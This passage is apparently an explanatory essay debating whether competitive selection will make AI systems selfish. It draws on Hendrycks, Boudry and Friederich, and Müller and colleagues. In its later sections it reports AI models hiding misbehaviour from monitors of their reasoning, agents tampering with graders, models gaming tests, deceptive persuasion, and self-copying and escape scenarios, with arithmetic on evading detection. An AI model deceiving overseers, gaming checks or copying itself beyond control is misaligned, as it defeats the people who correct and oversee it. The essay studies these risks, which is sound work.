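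A model that names its maker correctly may also have learned from a rival. The same work describes Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet Phi-4 did not score highest on the work's test for identity confusion. Its developers had probably removed such mistakes from the training data. Whether a model misnames its maker is therefore weak evidence of whether it learned from a rival. A more informative test is whether the model has become unusually good at predicting one rival's text, which Rawat and colleagues checked with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. If ordinary web text were the cause, models from many companies should get better at predicting the same popular chatbots' text at about the same time. Deliberate distillation should make one model suddenly better at predicting the text of the model it learned from.

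A common writing style could spread in the same two ways, but researchers dispute how much style models have in common. One study reported that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, an effect it called the Artificial Hivemind. Its main example was metaphors about time, which fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the answers and found no such split. They also objected that the study had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

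Even if models were proven to share a style, they might not have acquired it from one another, because companies also reward similar kinds of answers in training. Researchers could test this directly by pre-training two identical networks, one on web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the other on text from after it, then fine-tuning both in the same way. If only the network trained on newer text wrote like the popular chatbots, the style would have spread through the web. If both did, the fine-tuning would be the more likely source.

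## Whether competition selects for selfish AI

A tokenizer that makes Tamil text expensive to process doesn't help a model spread, and is common only because the models that use it are popular for other reasons. Hendrycks is concerned instead with traits that would help AI systems spread at people's expense, and argues that competition will make these traits common.

### The argument from competition

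The argument in Hendrycks's 2023 paper has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competing AI systems vary, keep traits from earlier systems and spread at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to steer it.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

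Hendrycks calls the conclusion likely in the paper, but on a lecture slide he writes without qualification that advanced AI systems "will be selfish".

He thinks how strong selection is depends on how quickly AI systems change, how many different ones exist, and how hard companies and countries compete. He finds it plausible that all three will make it strong. He also sees a trend in the history of AI towards systems that are more capable but harder to understand. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted, some of them dangerous. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency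 for performance, but weaker evidence about selfishness, because an opaque chess program is no more selfish than a transparent one. In Sober's terms, developers selected *for* ability, and the selection *of* opaque systems was a side effect.

Hendrycks begins his argument about selfishness with animals. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would leave fewer copies, so it would not last. He expects something similar among AI agents that companies use to make money. Suppose one agent is told never to break the law, and a rival is told not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. If it earns more, more companies will use it.

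Animals do sometimes help each other at a cost to themselves. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative if

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. Helping a sibling to raise three extra young at the cost of one is worthwhile, since 1.5 is more than 1. Hendrycks argues that people and AI systems are too different for this to make AI kind to people, which amounts to setting r near zero. Animals also help those who can return the favour, but he expects people to have little to offer once AI far surpasses them.

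Lo and Zhao find a substitute for relatedness. In their model, a condition like Hamilton's can favour helpful AI, with the accuracy of people's rewards playing the part of r. Here is a simple version. Suppose people give a reward worth B extra copies to a share h of helpful systems and, by mistake, to a share u of unhelpful ones. If being helpful costs c copies, it pays when

(h − u)B > c.

Let B be 3 and c be 1. If people reward 80 per cent of helpful systems and 10 per cent of unhelpful ones, selection favours helpfulness, because 3 × (0.8 − 0.1) is 2.1, which is more than 1. If they instead reward 60 per cent of the unhelpful ones, the result falls to 3 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.6, and selection no longer favours helpfulness. So whether selection favours selfishness depends partly on how well people can tell which systems help them.

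### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness by what a system does, so it requires no intentions. Behaviour is selfish if it helps to spread the system's own information, or that of similar systems, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense. It makes the ant it infects climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because it protects relatives that carry much of the same information. For the same reason, Hendrycks often calls AI systems selfish if they are kind to one another but not to people.

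His examples of selfish AI are very broad. They include a program that takes over someone's job, a product that becomes more addictive by removing users' controls, and a chatbot that people hesitate to switch off because it says "ouch". Another is AI that helps people develop more capable but less interpretable AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats this last example when it restates the argument.

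With a definition this broad, the premise that selection favours selfishness is almost true by definition, since selection favours whatever helps a thing to spread. Only the harm to people needs evidence. The conclusion is also less alarming, because the definition covers a program that replaces a clerk, as its buyer wanted, and would also cover the power loom. Hendrycks warns of a catastrophe in which people lose control of their future. That would require something more, such as systems that keep themselves running or gather resources against the wishes of the people in charge. Boudry and Friederich's narrower definition fits this danger better. They consider an AI that understands its own situation selfish to the extent that its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want.

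Dawkins's term "selfish gene" can add to the confusion. He used "selfish" as a metaphor for genes that behave as if they were trying to copy themselves. A gene that makes dogs gentle will spread if breeders like gentle dogs, so it is a selfish gene, but it does not make selfish dogs. The metaphor fits genes in any evolving population, wild or domesticated, so we can't use it to predict whether the animals will be selfish. Nor can we predict whether an AI will be selfish by applying the metaphor to its weights, habits or anything else that might be the replicator.

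### What dogs show about selection

Dogs are the main counterexample in Boudry and Friederich's reply. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies inherit some of it, and some dogs have more puppies than others, so dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. People often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. This selection has made these animals less selfish.

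Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument that AI meets the conditions for natural selection needs only Lewontin's minimal sense, in which it doesn't matter who or what does the selecting. But he supports the claim that natural selection favours selfishness with lions, flukes and cuckoos, which evolved by blind selection. If he means the minimal sense throughout, dogs, which people bred, are evidence against that claim. He could instead mean blind selection throughout, but he has not shown that AI undergoes it, because people decide which models to train, release and copy, and GPT-5 did not come from copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild.

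On this account, a domesticated animal is one whose reproduction people control, and it can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Boudry and Friederich by describing AI as the opposite of selfish, dominant or competitive, because people select it for usefulness. Selection for usefulness doesn't establish this, because a model can be useful to a swindler, and unconscious selection can spread traits that nobody asked for.

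Domestication can also be incomplete. In a popular summary of the Boudry and Friederich article, Boudry writes that after thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite and sheep still struggle at slaughter. AI developers have an advantage because language models have no wild ancestor, but they train base models on text by people, who are products of blind selection. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that this is why models sometimes appear to deceive or blackmail, since a model placed in a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. Imitating selfish people is different from having a lasting drive to survive, but developers may still have selfish behavior to breed out. Boudry also quotes the objection by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that people bred animals for traits such as fur and milk but will select AI for intelligence, which could weaken human control.

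Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix. He argues that people in charge of AI choose whatever keeps them competitive, even if they would prefer something safer, so nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. This is a reasonable point about how little freedom companies may have, but it does not show that competition selects for selfish AI. Dog breeders can also compete for customers without producing selfish dogs. Competition favours selfish AI only if selfish AI helps companies win, which depends on what buyers reward and what they can detect.

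### Language models in Darwinian space

Boudry and Friederich place AI in a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Instead of asking whether a population does or does not evolve by natural selection, Godfrey-Smith scores it on several scales and treats the scores as its position in a "Darwinian space". The philosopher O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five of the scales:

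- how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits
- how much individuals vary
- how strongly they compete
- how smoothly fitness changes as traits change
- how far success depends on an individual's own traits and not on accidents such as a lightning strike

Paradigm cases score well on such scales and can evolve complex new structures. Marginal cases meet the conditions only loosely. Boudry and Friederich's examples include empires, which grow and conquer without having clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not mutate. To compare AI with organisms, they also consider how large the changes are, how much is transferred between lineages, and how far intelligent agents direct variation and selection.

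| Dimension | Paradigm case in nature | Present language models | Effect on the inference to selfishness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High, with occasional errors | Exact for copied files; varies by trait in fine-tunes | None by itself |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Small changes to weights in most fine-tunes; large changes when a company trains a new model | Makes slow accumulation less likely, but a large step could add selfishness |
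| Horizontal transmission | Little | Common, through distillation and shared methods | Weakens selection between lineages for all traits |
| Direction of variation | Undirected | Mostly directed by developers | Weakens it if developers recognise and avoid selfish behaviour |
| Direction of selection | Blind | People choose by ability, price, approval and habit | Weakens it most, if people reject selfish behaviour |

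Accurate copying would preserve a selfish trait as well as a helpful one. Horizontal transmission doesn't rule out harmful evolution either, since bacteria have evolved antibiotic resistance despite it. Large designed changes matter more, because complex adaptations in nature usually build up through many small improvements, and a company that replaces its model with a very different one may interrupt that process.

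Boudry and Friederich consider directed selection the most important difference between AI development and natural evolution. Even if every mutation were random, a breeder who always rejected aggressive dogs would tend to get gentler ones. But directing selection doesn't by itself prevent harm, since a company that selects whichever model keeps people online longest may get one that is bad for its users.

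O'Connor doubts that one number can capture a population's position on each scale. For example, different traits may be copied with different fidelity, and an average would hide this. Godfrey-Smith answers by accepting rough scores such as high and low, and treating the space as an aid to thinking. O'Connor's worry is serious for language models because some of their traits survive fine-tuning much better than others. Fine-tunes normally keep their parent's tokenizer, but a hundred harmless training examples can remove most of a model's refusals. To predict whether selfishness would accumulate, we would need to know how well that trait survives fine-tuning.

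### When nobody wants the result

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce outcomes that no competitor intended. Hendrycks gives the example of overfishing, in which each fisher gains by catching more, though none wants the fish to run out. He also imagines a war in which leaders expect certain defeat if they keep their AI weapons under close control, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they give the weapons more autonomy. They may well take the risk. Competition would then make AI more dangerous without making selfishness an advantage. In the summary of his article with Friederich, Boudry says that even hostile governments want weapons that obey them.

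El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested something closer to ordinary business. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model writes two versions of a message.
2. Twenty simulated members of the public, played by GPT-4o mini, choose the version they prefer.
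3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the winning versions. In a second method, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.
4. The trained model competes against the original on new material, and GPT-4o checks both for false claims and other harms.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but harmful content became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where training with the second method raised the share containing disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. That trained model beat the original 57.5 per cent of the time. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

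Training on an audience's approval can produce deception that nobody requested, but it is less clear that the audience rewarded the deception. After the simpler training, Qwen misrepresented products in 1.4 per cent of its sales pitches, up from 0.9 per cent, but it won almost exactly half of its contests with the original. Fine-tuning itself may have made it less careful. Training a copy on randomly chosen pitches would help to show how much of the change came from competition. El and Zou also report a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. One method gained 6.3 points in sales and raised deception by 5.7 per cent, while the other gained 5.9 points and raised deception by 14 per cent.

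Boudry would call such a model domesticated, because it serves people who want sales. He compares AI bred for engagement to cigarettes that tobacco companies made addictive. The label is right on the narrow definition of selfishness, because a false claim about a camera does not show that the model wants to survive. On Hendrycks's broad definition, the model is selfish if the false claims lead more sellers to use it. Under either definition, domestication protects the breeder's interests, and the breeder here is the seller, not the customer.

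Competition can also make products safer. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete for passengers who care about safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and led to legal settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also point to nuclear power, which became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition between operators would erode safety standards.

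Both examples involve strict regulation as well as competition. Hendrycks cites aviation as a model for regulating AI, noting that US regulators must approve new aircraft designs and that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. In the summary of the Boudry and Friederich article, Boudry attributes nuclear safety largely to public fear of radiation, which led to very demanding rules. These histories show that competitive industries can become safer, but not that competition alone would have made them safer. Air passengers also share the danger with the crew, whereas a company that uses a deceptive model may profit while strangers are harmed.

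Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, while AI can cause harm in ways nobody has listed. They see no reason why this variety would favour selfishness, since each use has its own tests and requirements. But some selfish traits might be an advantage in nearly every use. Hendrycks compares an AI that a business can easily switch off with one built so tightly into daily operations that removing it would be costly. The second is likely to last longer, whether it writes advertisements or runs a warehouse.

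### Traits that breeders cannot see

Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers to plant and animal breeders to answer the objection that selection of AI is effectively blind because developers do not understand how their models work inside. People bred dogs and wheat for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Early breeders relied on trial and error and sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties. Modern plant breeders still use radiation to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones. Selection was not blind in any of these cases, because breeders could see the results.

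This answer works when behaviour in tests is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and a dog's temperament is fairly visible, but a model may behave badly only in situations its testers never tried. Hendrycks compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Regulators meant to reward low emissions but rewarded passing the test. Hendrycks also notes that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught.

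Boudry and Friederich reply that this reasoning risks being circular. An AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This objection is strong against the comparison with human aggression, which starts with people who are already aggressive, and against stories about an AI that plans its deception, but it is weaker against unplanned deception. A pit viper that looks like a vine fools birds without intending to, and so did its ancestors. In his later essay, Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception in this way, but says that deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations.

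A small calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose a selfish habit gives a system 10 per cent more successors than an honest rival, unless developers notice the habit and reject the system, which happens with probability d in each generation. The habit spreads if

1.1 × (1 − d) > 1.

Developers can therefore make the habit decline by catching slightly more than one carrier in 11. If they catch one in five, the habit loses 12 per cent per generation relative to honest systems. But if a variant shows the habit only outside tests, and developers catch it one time in 20, it gains 4.5 per cent per generation. Starting with one carrier for every 999 honest systems, the variant would need about 157 generations to reach half of the population, while the longest recorded lineages on Hugging Face have nearly 40 generations.

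Selection could therefore favour hidden selfishness, but at that rate it would take a long time. Hendrycks expects generations to become far shorter, perhaps minutes long, once AI systems develop their own successors. Harris's proof that selection for ability need not eliminate deception applies to that stage.

Training can produce concealment much sooner. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. These cases make it harder to dismiss apparent deception as storytelling. But neither involved a long series of models, each slightly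 more deceptive than the last, so they are not evidence that natural selection between models produced the behaviour.

Selfishness might also arise without evolution. The theory of instrumental convergence holds that nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, the theory rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. If the theory is correct, it could explain the initial selfishness an AI would need to hide its motives, and the charge of circularity would fail. But selection between models would then explain only how the selfishness survived.

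### If people stopped controlling reproduction

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human control. Both sides expect that if such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations, selfish ones would spread and resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They quote a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army deliberately sets up such a competition, letting millions of robots fight for control of a factory that the winners use to make more robots like themselves.

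Boudry and Friederich add that selection might not become blind even then, because highly capable AI systems could plan their own successors with at least as much foresight as human breeders. The comparison with lions would then be less apt, but the comparison with dogs would no longer be reassuring, since many dogs are gentle only because people wanted them to be.

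## Who controls the copying of models

Whether AI could go feral depends on how firmly people control its reproduction now. In an April 2026 PNAS paper on this question, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions in which people use it can themselves evolve. They expect such systems to emerge soon and think they could be dangerous well before AI matches human intelligence. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies in its summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The virus has no intelligence, but it has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

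### Breeders and ecosystems

In what Müller and colleagues call a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a standard for success. Variants become common because they spread well in an open environment, and people gradually lose control.

Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes what happened. Short programs copied themselves and competed for a computer's memory and processing time, and Ray gave them no goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and other parasites evolved that exploited the first ones. Cooperative programs appeared, and cheats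 invaded them. Tierra is good evidence that blind selection can produce selfish behaviour in very simple software. But as Boudry points out, Tierra was open only in the sense that nobody intervened, since the programs could not leave the computer.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to place. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. They then repeated the following steps 80 times:

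1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores on coding tests and few working offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement to itself and writes the code for it.
3. The new agent takes the tests.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

The best agent's score on a test of fixing software bugs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The underlying language model stayed the same, so all the improvement came from the code around it.

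Müller and colleagues think this system is "edging closer" to an ecosystem, because the agents also get better at modifying themselves. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, and the tests largely decide which agents reproduce. He is right about the current system. The agents cannot change how the program chooses parents, and one of its rules makes agents that already have many offspring less likely to be chosen, which does not happen in wild populations. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could let the system modify this process. If agents could rewrite these rules, Boudry's reply would no longer apply.

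A breeder both sets the standard and controls the copying, but one can happen without the other.

| Population | What decides which variants spread | What starts a copy | Who could end the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Test scores and the researchers' rules | A program the researchers wrote | The researchers |
| Tierra | Competition for memory and processing time | The programs themselves | Whoever runs the computer |
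| Open-weight models | Choices by many developers and users | A person, or software a person set up | Nobody |
| AI that copies itself across the internet (hypothetical) | Competition for computing power and success in avoiding deletion | The AI systems themselves | Nobody acting alone |

People are responsible for copying open-weight models, as they are with the Darwin Gödel Machine, but nobody can recall every copy, as would be the case with the hypothetical escaped AI.

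### Thousands of breeders

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication assumes central control. They think the spread of models looks more like ecology than husbandry, because anyone can cheaply copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competing companies all influence which versions spread.

Boudry answers that domestication rarely had central control either. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of breeders, many of whom had no plan for the breed. He adds that varied tastes should make all AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, since breeders took dogs in many directions.

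Boudry is right that adding more developers does not make selection blind. How much their variety helps depends on whether they want different things. If half of 100 developers prefer talkative models and half prefer terse ones, their preferences will cancel out or split the population into two breeds. But if all 100 also want a model that is cheap to run and easy to copy, their choices will together select for those traits. Developers can also converge without agreeing on what they want, by following the same public ranking. Most new derivatives of prominent open models are already built on one company's models, so having many developers has not prevented concentration.

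One criterion for deciding whether AI development is more like husbandry or ecology is control over reproduction, which Boudry uses in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them roam unsupervised, while open-weight models are mostly domesticated because a person usually decides to make each derivative. Müller and colleagues ask a more demanding question, which is whether people can still steer the population of models through all these separate decisions.

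Researchers could test whether developers control which models are copied by tracking an unwanted trait after developers learn about it. Suppose someone publicises a security flaw in a popular base model. If developers soon switch to unaffected models, the share of new derivatives with the flaw will fall, and developers will have acted as breeders without coordinating. If the share stays high even though developers say they want to avoid the flaw, their choices are not giving them control. Researchers would have to check that developers knew which models had the flaw, because otherwise they couldn't deliberately avoid it.

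Counting the copies that no person decided to make would also help. Software can already fine-tune, test and upload models automatically. If it also began choosing which models to fine-tune, and its owners stopped reviewing the results, open-weight models would become more like Tierra, no matter how many people still chose models by hand.

### Breeding for intelligence

People bred animals for traits that don't affect control, such as milk yield, but Müller and colleagues expect companies to select AI for cognitive ability, which would close "the very gap that enables human control".

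Boudry gives chess programs as a counterexample. People have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now easily beat the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a weak test because a chess program can do little except play chess. Companies now want AI that can write software and find security flaws, and a system would need the same abilities to copy itself onto other computers. Boudry is right that an ability is not a motive, but greater ability makes any remaining tendency to escape more dangerous. If a system tries to escape in one task in 1,000 and succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts, it escapes once in 100,000 tasks. If greater ability raises its success rate to 50 per cent, breeding for docility would have to make attempts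 fifty times rarer, or one in 50,000 tasks, to keep the risk the same.

The rabies example complicates the argument of Müller and colleagues, because the virus manipulates animals far more intelligent than itself. People could therefore lose control of a system no more intelligent than they are. But rabies acquired its methods through long blind selection, which language models have not undergone.

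### When later users want something else

A company may select its models for docility, but other people then adapt them. Müller and colleagues argue that online platforms may prefer versions that hold attention, attackers may want versions that are good at attacking, and markets may reward early release over safety. This later selection could bring selfish traits back.

Boudry accepts that this could cause harm but says people would still be breeding the models for traits they value. Müller and colleagues ask who was really in control when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its intoxicating ingredient. Boudry answers that people bred these plants for what they wanted from them, as with the cocker spaniel's floppy ears.

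The disagreement is partly about the word "selfish", but it affects what governments should do. Regulators can pursue swindlers who breed harmful models, but if harmful models spread without anyone wanting them to, regulators have to control the copying itself. Some traits raise both problems. For example, a spammer who selects models for evading filters is breeding for a trait that would also help a self-copying system avoid deletion.

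Docility is also easier to remove from a model than from a dog. A gentle breed normally stays gentle when its puppies change owners, but briefly fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can remove most of its refusals. Boudry points out that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart's view that competition is producing better alignment, meaning a closer match between what models do and what people want from them. Retraining improves the next release but doesn't change the open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

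### Control that selects for resistance

When doctors use an antibiotic widely, the bacteria that survive it multiply and resistance spreads. Müller and colleagues argue that controls on evolving AI will likewise select for systems that can get around them, unless the controls are completely effective.

Stricter control of ordinary copies selects more strongly for hiding if control of the hidden copies stays the same. Suppose each self-copying AI system is replaced every week by two copies, and investigators find and delete 90 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 40 per cent of those from a variant that hides better. Each week, the ordinary population shrinks to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 times its size, while the hidden variant grows to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times its size, an advantage of 1.2/0.2 = 6. If the investigators deleted only 60 per cent of the ordinary copies, the advantage would fall to 1.2/0.8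 = 1.5.

By the same arithmetic, control doesn't have to be perfect. If the investigators learn to delete 55 per cent of the hidden variant's copies, it will shrink by a tenth each week and die out, unless a variant that hides even better appears first. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, so we shouldn't expect eradication to be easy.

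Boudry agrees that control would select for resistance if AI systems were reproducing on their own. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he thinks people will need obedient AI to hunt down the disobedient systems. He points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks human extinction would require one system to improve so quickly that nobody had time to respond.

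The comparison with parasites holds only to the extent that AI needs people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but a competitor can survive without its rivals. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues give the example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. For now the parasite is the better comparison, because AI depends on people to maintain its hardware, but it would fit less well if machines took over that work.

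Escaped AI would also start with traits that people had given it. A commenter on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. How long such traits lasted in AI would depend on whether they made a system produce fewer copies of itself.

### Judging models by what they do

Boudry published a short version of his criticisms in PNAS. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026 that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because evaluators will have to judge complex AI by its "phenotype", or observable behaviour, and such tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes in his answer, *What Does AI Want?*, that judging AI this way is risky, but repeats that animal breeders worked the same way.

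If evaluators run n independent tests on a model and see no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, the model might still fail once in about 3,300 uses, or 300,000 times in a billion. This assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is optimistic. Dog breeders face the same uncertainty, but misjudging a dog affects only that dog and perhaps its puppies, while a company that misjudges a model may run millions of identical copies of it.

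Visible behaviour can also improve while the behaviour that matters gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an accidental example. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

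- Words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, those the model didn't mention became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2). In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less.

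This selection happened within training, where rewards and penalties changed the weights of a single model, and not between models. It therefore doesn't show that deceptive lineages leave more derivatives than honest ones. It does support Müller and colleagues' concern about evaluation, since a dog breeder who rejected every puppy that growled could also end up with dogs that bite without warning.

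Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour hidden violations of safety rules whenever breaking a rule earns more reward on average than keeping it, even after penalties from an imperfect monitor.

Boudry doubts that such behaviour is really deception, because he thinks a deceiver must have something to gain, as a moth's genes do when false markings on its wings help it survive. A deployed language model gains no offspring by misleading anyone. This is a reasonable objection to calling the model selfish, but it doesn't help an evaluator. The model in Google's experiment had no offspring to gain either, and its reasoning still became a worse guide to its behaviour.

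### How much precaution

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. The principle is that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of human society, Müller and colleagues conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

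Boudry replies that precaution can also cause deaths. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He accepts, however, that a stricter rule may be appropriate for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

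The Rio wording specifies cost-effective measures, so it doesn't justify planning for the worst case regardless of expense. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would be a small burden for most developers, and both sides want one. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues recommend something much broader, that human control over AI reproduction should be centralised, absolute and complete. If this covered ordinary models, companies could no longer publish weights for anyone to copy. The case for that depends on whether open-weight models are already close to an ecosystem, which Boudry disputes.

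### How near uncontrolled copying is

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability but argue that it could allow an ecosystem to begin. They were more cautious in their April paper. According to The Brighter Side of News, they wrote that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that self-improving systems mostly remained in closed test environments.

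Copying itself once doesn't make a system able to sustain a population. Epidemiologists face a similar question with a new virus, and they answer it with R, the average number of people each patient infects. For AI, R could be the average number of lasting copies that each system makes without human help, after defenders have deleted what they can find. If R is below 1, an escape dies out after an average total of

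1 / (1 − R)

systems, including the first. That is two systems if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. At R = 1 the formula has no finite value, and above 1 the population can grow until it runs out of computers or defenders improve. The experiments show that R can be above zero under favourable conditions. They don't show that it exceeds 1 on the open internet, where copies need computing power that somebody pays for and may notice missing.

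Boudry thinks it plausible that AI will eventually reproduce in the wild, either by accident or because someone releases it deliberately. He expects dangerous traits to take very many generations to evolve after that. Müller and colleagues think AI could evolve them much faster. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), they argue that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and then find the code for them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages. Boudry's estimate would then be too long, because it assumes that variation is blind.

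The two sides also argued over a comparison with COVID-19. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that selection in the wild had shaped coronaviruses for hundreds of millions of years before one reached people, whereas people have always controlled the breeding of AI. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists knew the routes by which new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, since many epidemiologists before 2020 had considered influenza the most likely source of the next pandemic.

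### A threshold for evolvability

To turn the distinction between breeders and ecosystems into measurable thresholds, Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment". It covers a model together with the software around it and checks for five properties:

1. The system can copy itself or start new instances.
2. Changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist and pass to later versions.
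3. Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
4. Some versions do better than others because of test scores, engagement, sales or success in avoiding detection.
5. The system can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, rented computers or a robot.

A system can change without new training of its weights. Rana and Singh cite an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. An evaluator who tested only the underlying model would miss those changes.

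Most of these properties are common on their own. A family of fine-tunes on Hugging Face has inheritance, variation and selection, but people do the copying. The Darwin Gödel Machine generates new agents, but in a closed test environment. A regulator who only counted properties would give both high scores, so the regulator needs to assess whether the properties work together without a person involved.

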